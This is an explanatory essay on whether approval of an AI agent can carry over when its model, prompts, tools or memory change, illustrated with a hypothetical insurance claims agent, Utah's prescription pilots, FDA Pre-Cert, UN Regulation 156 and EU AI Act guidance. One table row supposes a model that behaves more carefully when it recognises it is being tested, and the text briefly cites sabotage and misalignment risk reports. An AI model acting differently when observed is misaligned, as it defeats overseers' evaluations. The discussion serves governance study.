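# Whether approval of an AI model can carry over when the model is retrained or updated

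## Staged approval and models that keep changing

Staged licensing gives an AI system autonomy in steps. A regulator, or a company that governs its own systems, first lets the system work under close human review, then reduces the review as evidence of safe work builds up. Each step ends in an approval, which permits the system to act at a stated level of autonomy. In official documents, an approval is also called an authorization, a licence or a certificate. Most of the evidence comes from the system's service record, which is the number of tasks it has handled in real use and how many went wrong.

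The US state of Utah uses this method for software that renews prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), an AI system from the company Doctronic may renew medication that a clinician has already prescribed. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. The state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the system must show consistent safety in the first phase before the second can begin. A later agreement, with the company Legion, covers psychiatric medication and sets numerical thresholds. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the software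 on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

Researchers have proposed more general schemes. In *ARC* (2026), a governance design for robots, autonomy is provisional at first and counts as earned once the robot's logged, supervised operation meets set thresholds. If the robot later fails the conditions, it drops one level without waiting for a human decision. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) grants autonomy one skill at a time, and each promotion after the entry stage requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the same rule to medicine, where a system must accumulate evidence before it receives autonomy.

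These schemes rely on real use because laboratory tests do not measure reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) explains that a benchmark score summarizes behaviour on selected tasks, whereas reliability is the chance that a service will work without failure in future use under stated conditions. The tasks in a service record come from the same kind of use that the approval will cover.

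All of this assumes the system that earned the record is the same one that will act under the approval. *ARC* notes that this assumption is a problem because developers design AI-based workers to change, and a certificate issued at one point in time does not account for those changes.

1. A service record is evidence about the system that produced it.
2. Developers and operators change AI systems before a useful record has built up.
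3. So an approval either lapses at every change or rests on evidence about a system that no longer runs.

### Proven-in-use rules

The first premise is an old one in safety engineering. Engineers sometimes argue that an existing component is safe enough for a safety-critical role because it is "proven in use", meaning that it has already worked for long enough. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. Schäbe and Braband (2015) report in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that a SIL 1 claim requires 300,000 operating hours without a dangerous failure. For SIL 3 and 4, the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours, at least two years of experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation "also of minor changes during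 operation time".

A single unit would need 34 years to collect 300,000 hours and 114 years to collect a million, so engineers pool the hours of many units. Pooling makes sense only if the units are alike.

Schäbe and Braband show where the requirement for sameness comes from. They treat software as a fixed mapping from the history of its inputs to an output. The faults are the input histories that lead to a wrong output. They are in the software from the start, but the failures look random because the environment supplies inputs more or less at random. If each fault is rarely triggered, the faults are independent of one another, and the process that triggers them is stationary (its statistics do not drift), then the failures approach a Poisson process. In such a process the failure rate λ is constant, and the probability of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt). Because the rate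 is constant, past operating hours can support a claim about future ones.

Changing the software violates the stationarity assumption. Schäbe and Braband conclude that even after a bug fix, engineers must usually regard the component as a different one. This conclusion is strict, but a fix meant to improve the software can also introduce a new fault, and hours logged before the fix are no evidence against a fault that did not yet exist. Other models allow the failure rate to vary as the software changes, but they require an assumption about how it varies.

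Schäbe and Braband give two historical examples of misleading operating records. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. On their rough assumptions, the machines had logged about 50,000 flawless hours by the day before the first incident, a sixth of what SIL 1 requires. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation subsystem from Ariane 4 and failed on its test flight in 1996. It accelerated sideways faster than Ariane 4, and the reused software could not handle the larger values. Although the code was unchanged, its record on Ariane 4 lost its value because the environment had changed.

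Unlike such software, language models usually pick their words partly at random. This barely weakens the argument, because Schäbe and Braband treat randomness inside a program the same way as randomness in its inputs. Zhao, who applies the same tradition to language models, also ties each reliability claim to a frozen version of the service.

### What can change in an AI system

To illustrate the possible changes, suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to pay claims without human sign-off. The agent is built on a model that the insurer rents from a developer. The agent pays 1,000 claims a day and has so far paid 40,000 without a serious error, such as a large payment on a fraudulent claim.

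| Part | Meaning | A change in the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces; one fixed set is a version | The developer replaces the model with a successor |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that changes the weights of an existing model | The insurer trains the model on its own past claims |
| Prompts | Standing written instructions to the model | The insurer adds a paragraph on storm damage |
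| Tools | Programs and data sources that the model can use | The agent gains access to a database of repair costs |
| Scaffolding | Software that gives the model its tools, memory and sequence of steps | The insurer drops a second check before payment |
| Inference compute | The computation that the model spends on each task | The insurer shortens the model's reasoning to save money |
| Conditions of use | The tasks, people and circumstances that the system meets | The insurer begins to accept travel claims |

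A configuration is a version together with its prompts, tools, filters and settings. Zhao's list of what an assessor must hold fixed also includes document retrieval, the storage of earlier answers for reuse, and the routing of requests between models. Zhao adds that an agent's tools, memory and outside services can change independently of the model. The insurer could therefore keep the same version for a year and still end up with a different system.

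Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. A change of wording therefore isn't necessarily harmless just because the meaning stays the same. But the experiment used test questions, so it doesn't show how often a reworded prompt would cause failures in service.

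The insurer could try to avoid the problem by freezing the system. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject a general halt to updates because a frozen system becomes less suited to its environment as that environment changes. In insurance, repair prices rise and fraudsters learn what the agent lets through. A freeze also covers only the parts the insurer controls, and the last row of the table is mostly outside its control.

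### How long a useful record takes

Whether the second premise holds depends on how much evidence counts as useful. By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system completes n tasks with no failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug regulation, where it sets an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had.

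If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p at which a run of n successes would still have a 5% chance. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

For the claims agent, 40,000 clean payments support a serious-error rate below about 1 in 13,000. If the insurer's target is 1 in 10,000, the agent needs 30,000 clean payments, which it reached in 30 days. At the same pace, a target of 1 in 100,000 would take 300 days, and a target of 1 in a million would take three million clean payments, or a little over eight years.

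These are minimum times. A single serious error among the 40,000 claims would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 8,400, and the agent would miss even the easiest of the three targets. The rule also assumes that the claims are independent, and they may not be. If one fraud ring files 500 similar claims, they amount to far fewer than 500 separate tests. Zhao warns more generally that 2,000 linked responses can hold much less information than 2,000 independent trials. Schäbe and Braband require that operators be able to observe every failure and that they record it, but operators may not discover a fraudulent claim until months after payment, when the agent has already passed its 30 days.

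AI developers release new models on a much shorter cycle than eight years. Anthropic released its general-use model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later, on September 1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, five months after Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

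If an agent handles r tasks a day and runs for T days before its next change, its own record can support a bound of about 3/(rT) at best. An insurer that adopted each of these releases on its first day would have run Fable 5 for 84 days and Fable 5.1 for 69. At 1,000 claims a day, clean records would support bounds of about 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 23,000. To support a bound of 1 in a million within 84 days, the agent would have to pay about 36,000 claims a day.

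So the second premise is false for a high-volume agent with a modest target, which can build a new record within weeks, but true where failures must be very rare or tasks arrive slowly. It holds for Utah's pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, listed no serious safety incidents after about three months. But even if there were none among all 250 patients in the first phase, the rule of three would support only an incident rate below 1.2%.

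The Doctronic pilot also shows that results collected during staged approval can prompt changes to the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system was still in its first phase after seven months. In the first five months, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended and had judged 31% of its refusals overly cautious. One of the company's founders said that the company could "tune the system" in response so that it approves more. The pilot's agreement provides for clinical outcomes to be fed back into training. Such tuning may well improve the service, but the phases are defined by numbers of patients rather than versions of the system, and the physicians' ratings would describe the system as it was before the tuning.

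### Three possible answers

An approver who faces a changed system can let the old record count in full, in part or not at all.

Under full carry-over, the new version of a model keeps the old version's entire record and its approval. This requires no new testing and never interrupts service. A scheme that counts tasks or patients without tracking versions has the same effect, even if unintentionally. To defend full carry-over, an approver must claim that the change did not affect the failure rate, which the old record cannot show.

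Under a full reset, the successor starts again at the first stage. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which the developer must repeat the whole certification procedure with an updated agent and updated evidence when the agent's technical specifications or operating environment change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to enforce such a rule in software by tying authority to markers such as a version number or an activation token, so that a changed system cannot act under authority derived for its predecessor.

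A reset is consistent with the first premise, but it requires a lot of human review. If the insurer adopted each new Fable model on release, its agent would be back under review for 30 of Fable 5's 84 days and 30 of Fable 5.1's 69 days, even with the modest target of 1 in 10,000. With a target of 1 in a million, the agent would never leave review. A strict reset also gives the insurer a reason not to fix a known fault, because the fix would end the approval.

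Partial carry-over treats the first premise as a matter of degree. An old model's record is some evidence about its successor, and the more similar the two systems are, the better that evidence is. The successor therefore keeps part of the credit and earns the rest. The approver has to decide which changes are large enough to reopen the approval and how steeply to discount the old record. Laws such as the EU AI Act set legal triggers for the first decision, and statisticians have methods for the second. If the claims agent moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, its 40,000 clean payments would count as somewhere between zero and 40,000, and the length of the next period of human review would depend on that figure.

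## What an approval can be attached to

Before anyone can decide whether an approval covers a changed system, the approver has to specify what was approved. Suppose an approval names only "the claims agent", and an insurer then moves the agent from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. One official could argue that the agent is the same and another that it is new, and the wording would support both. The approver can be more exact by attaching the approval to the weights, the full configuration, the family of models from one training run, the function the agent performs, or the process for updating the agent. This choice determines which changes the approver hears about.

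### Exact weights

The narrowest approval covers a single version of a model and ends whenever the weights change. Retraining from scratch, brief fine-tuning and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model needs less computing power to run) all end it.

Anyone who holds the weights can check such an approval easily. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The approver records the hash in the approval and later compares it with the hash of the model in use. But the insurer rents its model and never sees the file, so it has only the model's name and the developer's assurance to rely on. Qin, Luan and colleagues (*Governable Individuals*, 2026), writing about robots that keep learning after deployment, point out that a provider can change the model behind a stable name without breaking any promise.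 They know of no robotics incident with this cause. Behavioural tests expose a substitute only if it behaves differently on them.

To keep the approval, the insurer has to freeze the version. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe, a frozen version fits a changing environment less well. It also keeps its known flaws. Suppose the agent accepts one kind of forged invoice, which appears in 1 of every 50,000 claims. The chance that the agent would make 40,000 payments without encountering one is 45%. Then fraudsters discover the flaw, and the forgery begins to appear in 1 of every 500 claims. The agent's failure rate rises a hundredfold with no change to its weights, from one bad payment every 50 days to two a day.

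The insurer could block the forgery with a filter outside the model and keep the approval, because the weights wouldn't change. The approval would also stand if the insurer removed a filter or gave the agent a tool it had never used. Tying approval only to weights is therefore too strict about some changes and doesn't account for others.

The developer may also end the freeze. Qin and colleagues note that providers retire and replace the models they serve on their own schedules. An insurer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can keep it for as long as it likes, but one that rents access to a model needs a contract that keeps the old version available. Without such a contract, the approval lasts only until the developer withdraws the model.

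### The full configuration

An approval of the full configuration covers the combination that produced the 40,000 clean payments, so it matches the service record better than an approval of the weights alone, but it ends when any part of the configuration changes.

European guidance supports looking at the whole combination of model and surrounding system. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could significantly affect the EU market. The chapter covers only models, not the systems built on them, but it asks developers to consider the surrounding software and the computing power available in use, because these can change how well safety measures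 work. It lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the possible sources of risk. Developers who follow the Code must also test a model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect it to have in use.

Checking a configuration takes at least two parties, because the insurer knows its own prompts, tools and filters, while the developer knows the weights and any instructions or filters it applies. The Code reflects this split by requiring a developer to describe how its model fits into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". An approver would need a declaration from each party, and each would have to report its own changes.

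The main weakness is that configurations don't last. Their parts change on separate schedules, and the rates of change add up. Suppose the insurer gets a new model every 12 weeks, revises its prompts every 4 weeks and changes a tool every 6 weeks. The configuration then changes 1/12 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 1/2 times a week, or once every two weeks on average. Two weeks gives 14,000 payments, and if none has a serious error, that supports a serious-error rate below about 1 in 4,700. The insurer's target of 1 in 10,000 requires 30 days without a change, so the agent would never qualify, because the insurer revises the prompts every 28 days.

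An approval can survive more updates if the approver lists only the parts of the system that matter for safety and attaches the approval to those. The approval then depends on that list, and the formatting experiment that Zhao cites suggests that the list should include prompts, even when edits to them look trivial.

A configuration also leaves out the conditions of use. If the insurer began sending travel claims to the agent without changing its prompts or tools, the approved configuration would be unchanged, but it would be doing work for which it had no record.

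### The model family

A much broader approval would cover every version that a developer derives from the same starting point. EU policy defines a model this broadly. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training in which it acquires its general capabilities. Anything the developer or someone acting on its behalf does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model's life. The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the original developer's later work, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, never produces a new model.

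The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This rule does not apply to the original developer.

The European Commission's reason for its broad definition is that developers work in overlapping steps, so it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. Developers merge sets of weights, quantise models and use distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not binding, but it bases its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, its power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026.

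The Commission uses its broad definition of a model to assign duties. A developer must keep its documentation current throughout the model's life, and the developer of a model with systemic risk must also keep assessing that risk, with more thorough work at intervals and before key decisions. Because the definition is broad, these duties are continuous, and a developer can't avoid them by renaming a model. If an approver used the same definition to grant permission, a heavily retrained model would inherit its predecessor's approval without a test.

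The guidelines describe one decision that resembles an approval. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission agrees, the developer is exempt from the extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially. So although the Commission counts the whole family as one model, it ties a favourable decision to specific facts about that model.

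The Code of Practice defines "model" more flexibly. Samwald and colleagues accept that one model may have many versions, for instance with different fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. When a developer assesses systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, even those with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. When a developer compares models, for instance to show that a new one is as safe as a reference model, "model" means a single version.

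Each of the two meanings suits a different kind of evidence. A dangerous capability in one version is a reason to worry about the other versions, which share most of its training, but a good record is weaker evidence about them because later training may have removed whatever made that version safe. For the claims agent, an approver could reasonably suspend every Fable 5 model after a serious failure in one, but still approve each model separately.

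Family membership is also hard to verify from outside. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would count as one model under the Commission's rule if they came from the same pre-training run, but the version numbers don't show that, so the insurer would have to ask the developer. Even confirmed membership is weak evidence of how a model behaves. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned openly available models and quickly and materially changed their capabilities, with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. The commentary concerns changes by outside companies, but a developer could use the same technique to make an equally large change, and the model would stay in the same family.

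### The function and its limits

An approver could also approve a job without specifying which model does it. The claims agent might be allowed to pay motor and home claims of up to $5,000 each and have to refer everything else to a person. The approval would still hold if the insurer replaced the model, but the insurer would need new permission to raise the cap or add travel claims.

Qin and colleagues develop this idea in detail. They write a "boundary contract" that states what an agent is for, what it may not do, how much authority it has, which capabilities it may use, who may update it and how auditors can inspect it. They treat a hash of this contract as the agent's identity. Software outside the model intercepts each proposed action and classifies it by what it would read, write, change or spend. If these effects fall within the contract, the action goes ahead and the system logs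 it. Anything that would widen the contract needs the operator's signature and results in a new hash.

Qin and colleagues place the limits outside the model because training did not enforce them reliably. In their experiments with both small open models and leading ones, agents that learned to refuse certain actions became generally cautious but did not learn the operator's specific rule. Their governance tests also could not distinguish between two leading models. They built the systems they describe, and they state that their guarantee holds only if the software that classifies effects is sound.

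Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. The insurer's payment system can block any transfer above $5,000, whatever the model proposes, and an auditor can confirm this from the bank records. Limiting the model to motor and home claims requires a judgement about each claim, and if the same model makes that judgement, the limit is only as reliable as the model.

The larger problem is that a cap limits the loss from each error but not how often errors occur. The payment system would allow a $4,000 payment on a forged invoice, for example, because the amount is within the limit. Judging by the agent's record, serious errors on 1,000 claims a day would lose at most about $375 a day, if each cost the full $5,000. A successor that failed on 1 claim in 100 could lose $50,000 a day without exceeding its authority.

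Qin and colleagues argue that months of good behaviour cannot prove that an agent's authority has not widened unnoticed, so the proof has to come from the system's architecture. That is a fair criticism of using a track record to establish limits, but a track record is still needed to show how well the agent works within them. Their scheme also treats a switch to a new model supplier as a widening of authority that needs a signature. An approval of the function alone is therefore most defensible where the limits are so tight that even a poor model could do little harm.

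### The update process

Finally, an approval can be attached to the process a company uses to make and test changes to its model. The approver audits this process once, and updates that follow it need no separate approval. The approval comes into question if the company changes the process or stops following it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explored this approach in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. It started the pilot in July 2017 because software makers update their products far faster than the 1976 legal framework was designed for. The FDA planned to appraise each company and then shorten the review of its individual products. An FDA official told a trade audience that the agency wanted to use what it could learn "about an organization, rather than just about a product", according to RAPS's *Industry praises FDA's digital health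 Pre-Cert*. RAPS's *Companies reflect on first steps in digital health* lists the participants as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because a US agency needs clearance from the White House budget office before it collects identical information from ten or more parties.

FDA staff appraised how the companies designed, tested and maintained software. As the FDA reported in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), they identified 250 performance indicators and metrics, including some for complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). To test the appraisals, they first went back to past applications and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Later, they assembled mock applications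 from the appraisals and compared them with real reviews of new types of device.

The summaries worked poorly. Reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company had passed or a detailed report, but anything in between raised more questions than it answered. The early appraisals also had no criteria set in advance, so their results were too vague to support a regulatory decision.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law. It could not require companies to supply the extra information. It could formally apply the scheme only to new types of device, which left few products available for the pilot, and any rules it set for such a product would also have bound equivalent products from companies outside the pilot.

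New legislation could remove those obstacles, but the FDA also found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were especially valuable for high-risk and novel ones. It had not yet worked out how to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that the insurer tests every new model on thousands of old claims and still not know how often Fable 5.1 pays a fraudulent one.

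Vehicle regulators already use process approval, though in a more limited role. In most vehicle approval schemes, an authority tests a representative vehicle and then approves the type. Regulation 156 (UN, 2021) added the condition that the carmaker must have satisfactory procedures for software updates and hold a certificate for its software update management system. The Dutch vehicle authority audits the system before it issues the certificate and keeps checking it afterwards (RDW, *Software updates*). A certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. If it expires rather than being withdrawn, existing vehicle approvals remain valid.

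A carmaker that holds the certificate must still assess and record, for each update, whether the change affects an approved system, whether it adds or alters a function, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. It must notify the authority of any modification that affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the documents supporting the approval. The authority then either accepts that the modified type still complies or asks for another test report.

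An identification number, the RXSWIN, links the approval to the software. The X stands for the UN regulation concerned. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering software, whose number would begin with RX79. For each number, the carmaker keeps a register of the relevant software versions before and after every update, with hashes or similar checks. The carmaker has to change the number when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. The number can stay the same after smaller updates, but the register still includes them, so an inspector can later find every change the carmaker judged too minor to need approval.

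For the claims agent, the scheme would require a certified procedure for testing new models and prompts, a register of configurations, and a number tied to the approved configuration. The scheme relies on the company to recognise which updates matter, and this would be harder for the insurer than for a carmaker. An engineer who edits steering software can often trace the functions that use the edited code, but retraining adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks at once, so the insurer would have to find the effects by testing.

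The second difficulty is divided responsibility. Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had certified a carmaker's management system and another had approved the vehicle. In March 2026 it proposed that one authority do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. The UK objected that this would have huge consequences for carmakers that use several authorities. With AI, responsibility is likely to be divided from the start, since an insurance regulator may approve the claims agent but have no power over the developer that trains its model.

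The table applies the five kinds of approval to four changes in the claims agent. "Ends" means that the insurer needs a new decision.

| Change | Weights | Configuration | Family | Function and limits | Update process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 replaces Fable 5 | Ends | Ends | Stands if both came from one pre-training run | Stands | Stands if the insurer followed the process |
| The insurer removes a fraud filter | Stands | Ends | Stands | Stands | Stands if the insurer followed the process |
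| The agent receives travel claims, with no other change | Stands | Stands | Stands | Ends | Stands if the insurer followed the process |
| The insurer stops testing new prompts before use | Stands | Stands until a prompt changes | Stands | Stands | Ends |

Each of these changes could raise the failure rate, and no single column covers them all. The UN scheme handles them better because it combines an approved vehicle type, a register of its software and a certified process. An approver could do the same for the claims agent by fixing its function and limits, recording the configuration that produced the service record, and making an audited update process a condition of the approval.

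### Systems that learn in service

The changes discussed so far happen at known moments, but a system that learns from its own work may change with every task, which leaves no obvious version to approve. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use as a person does. Partial forms already existed. The coding company Cursor updated one of its models several times a day, and several laboratories offered memory features that carry information about a user from one session to the next.

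Under these conditions, an approval of exact weights or a full configuration would soon have too little evidence behind it. If the claims agent's weights changed four times a day, each version would make 250 payments, and a record without failures would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 1.2%. If the weights changed after every payment, each version would have a record of one payment, which provides almost no assurance.

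An agent with memory can learn even while its weights stay fixed. Qin and colleagues distinguish a local correction, such as a note that a certain glass shelf bends and the robot should grip lower, from a general rule to override grip limits when uncertain. The general rule changes the robot's authority, even though it is stored as a memory. The claims agent might similarly record the useful fact that one garage charges more than most, or conclude that it can skip the invoice check for any garage it has paid before. A hash of the weights would be identical in both cases. An approver who allows memory therefore has to treat its contents as part of the configuration or control what those memories can cause the agent to do.

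The family rule also becomes unclear, because the Commission treats the developer's changes differently from those of other companies. If a model on the developer's servers learns from the insurer's claims, either company could plausibly be the one modifying it. Wilf-Townsend uses an insurance example to raise the related question of who is liable. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and may be the least able of the three to detect it.

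Changes after release also weaken approval of the developer's process. Wilf-Townsend argues that a regulator that examines how a company develops its models will miss changes that happen after release, when people who know less about the models are using them. He suggests that regulators may turn to continuous monitoring, to inspecting individual copies, or to controlling how developers let models change. The last option could restore fixed versions of a model. For example, the insurer could let one copy learn in the background while a frozen copy pays the claims, and swap them every two months after testing. The agent would learn more slowly, but each version would have time to make the 30,000 payments that the insurer's target requires.

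The function and its limits survive continual learning best, which is why Qin and colleagues attach identity to the contract. The payment cap still applies on the hundredth day, however much the agent has learned. The failure rate can change as the agent learns, and separate copies make it harder to measure. If the insurer runs 20 identical copies of the agent, each handling 50 claims a day, it can pool their records. Once each copy learns from its own claims, a single copy would need 600 days to make 30,000 payments, and it would keep changing during that time.

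## Which changes reopen an approval

If an approver records the claims agent's full configuration, and the configuration changes every two weeks, the insurer will report about 26 changes a year, most of them harmless. A trigger is a rule that determines which changes reopen an approval. An overly sensitive trigger keeps the agent under review almost all the time, while a very different system can work under the old approval if the trigger is too lax.

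Few AI models need approval before release, so most existing triggers reopen something weaker than an approval, such as a risk assessment, a public report or a company's legal status. An approver could still use the same triggers, which differ mainly in what they measure.

### Compute

The simplest measure of a change is how much computation it took. The European Commission's one-third rule, for example, applies when a company modifies another company's model using more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects modifications to exceed this threshold only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

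The rule uses compute as a stand-in for something harder to measure, which is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as the underlying test and the one-third figure as only an indicative criterion for it. Companies that cannot find out or estimate the original compute use a fixed threshold instead, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

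The insurer would stay far below the limit. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes in training. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the model on its 40,000 past claims, each 2,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times, for a total of 240 million tokens. If the developer trained the original model on 10 trillion tokens, the insurer has used 0.0024% of the original compute, about one 14,000th of the limit. Changing prompts, tools or filters uses no training compute, so the rule can never apply to those changes.

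Anthropic once used a more refined measure for its own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment of dangerous capabilities when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. The policy gave two ways to meet this condition:

- The model's "effective compute" had grown at least fourfold.
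- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolding, had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses test results as an equivalent amount of training. If a model improves on relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the training compute, its effective compute has grown fourfold, even if the improvement came from better algorithms. Because the measure depends on performance, it is closer to a capability test than its name suggests. New models were compared with the last fully assessed model, so two successive doublings would also have met the condition.

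Anthropic based its six-month rule on calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and prompting. It had earlier used three months, but found that its teams then prioritized frequent testing over thorough testing. In one case, Anthropic reported, evaluators finished three days late because they were still trying to draw out the model's full abilities.

If this policy had still applied in 2026, and Fable 5 had received a comprehensive assessment on its release in June, the six-month rule would not have required a new assessment for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2, because both came out within five months. Only a fourfold rise in effective compute, or a discretionary decision by the officer in charge of the policy, would have required one. The insurer could have replaced the claims agent's model twice without reopening the approval.

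### Capability

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, contains neither figure. Under this policy, the company publishes an analysis of a model's risks when it publicly releases the model and judges it "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The analysis covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

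A separate trigger covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish. It also publishes a general risk report every three to six months, even if it has not released a new model.

The policy doesn't define "significantly". Anthropic avoids fixed tests because it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In February 2026, it had already reported that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed one threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Doing so required more subjective assessments than the company liked. It therefore wrote a sabotage risk report for its new model without waiting for proof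 that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

A vague trigger is sensible here because doubt leads to more analysis. But only the developer can apply the new rule, whereas an outsider could check the old six-month rule against a calendar. An approver who adopted the new rule would need to specify the tests and how large a difference in scores counts as significant.

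Capability also matters more for some risks than for others. A model can't help someone build a biological weapon if it lacks the necessary knowledge, so a rise in capability is a good reason to review the approval again. But the claims agent's approval depends on how often it makes serious errors. A successor could accept a type of forged invoice that its predecessor rejected and still score the same on general tests, so it wouldn't set off a capability trigger. A cheaper, less capable model wouldn't set it off either, even if it made serious errors more often.

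### Effect on the safety justification

The EU's Code of Practice more directly tests whether a change has undermined the reasons for considering the model safe. Before release, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margins the developer has allowed. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

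Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds, and each has a counterpart for the claims agent.

| Ground in the Code | Counterpart for the claims agent |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has occurred | More than 5% of claims now include AI-generated photographs, a limit named in the approval |
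| The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute | The insurer fine-tunes the model on past claims |
| The model's use or its integration into other systems has changed materially | The agent begins to receive travel claims |
| The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss | Another insurer's agent, built on the same model, pays a series of forged claims |
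| New developments show that earlier tests were less valid, or the assessment less accurate, than the developer believed | Researchers find that the model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test |

Unlike triggers based on compute or capability, the last two grounds can reopen an assessment even if nobody has changed the system.

Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model and offers the changed model on the market must finish the full risk assessment and the updated report before release. When something else, such as an incident, triggers the assessment, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish both. It must then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days. It may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

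The Code also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models on the market every six months. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted reference model.

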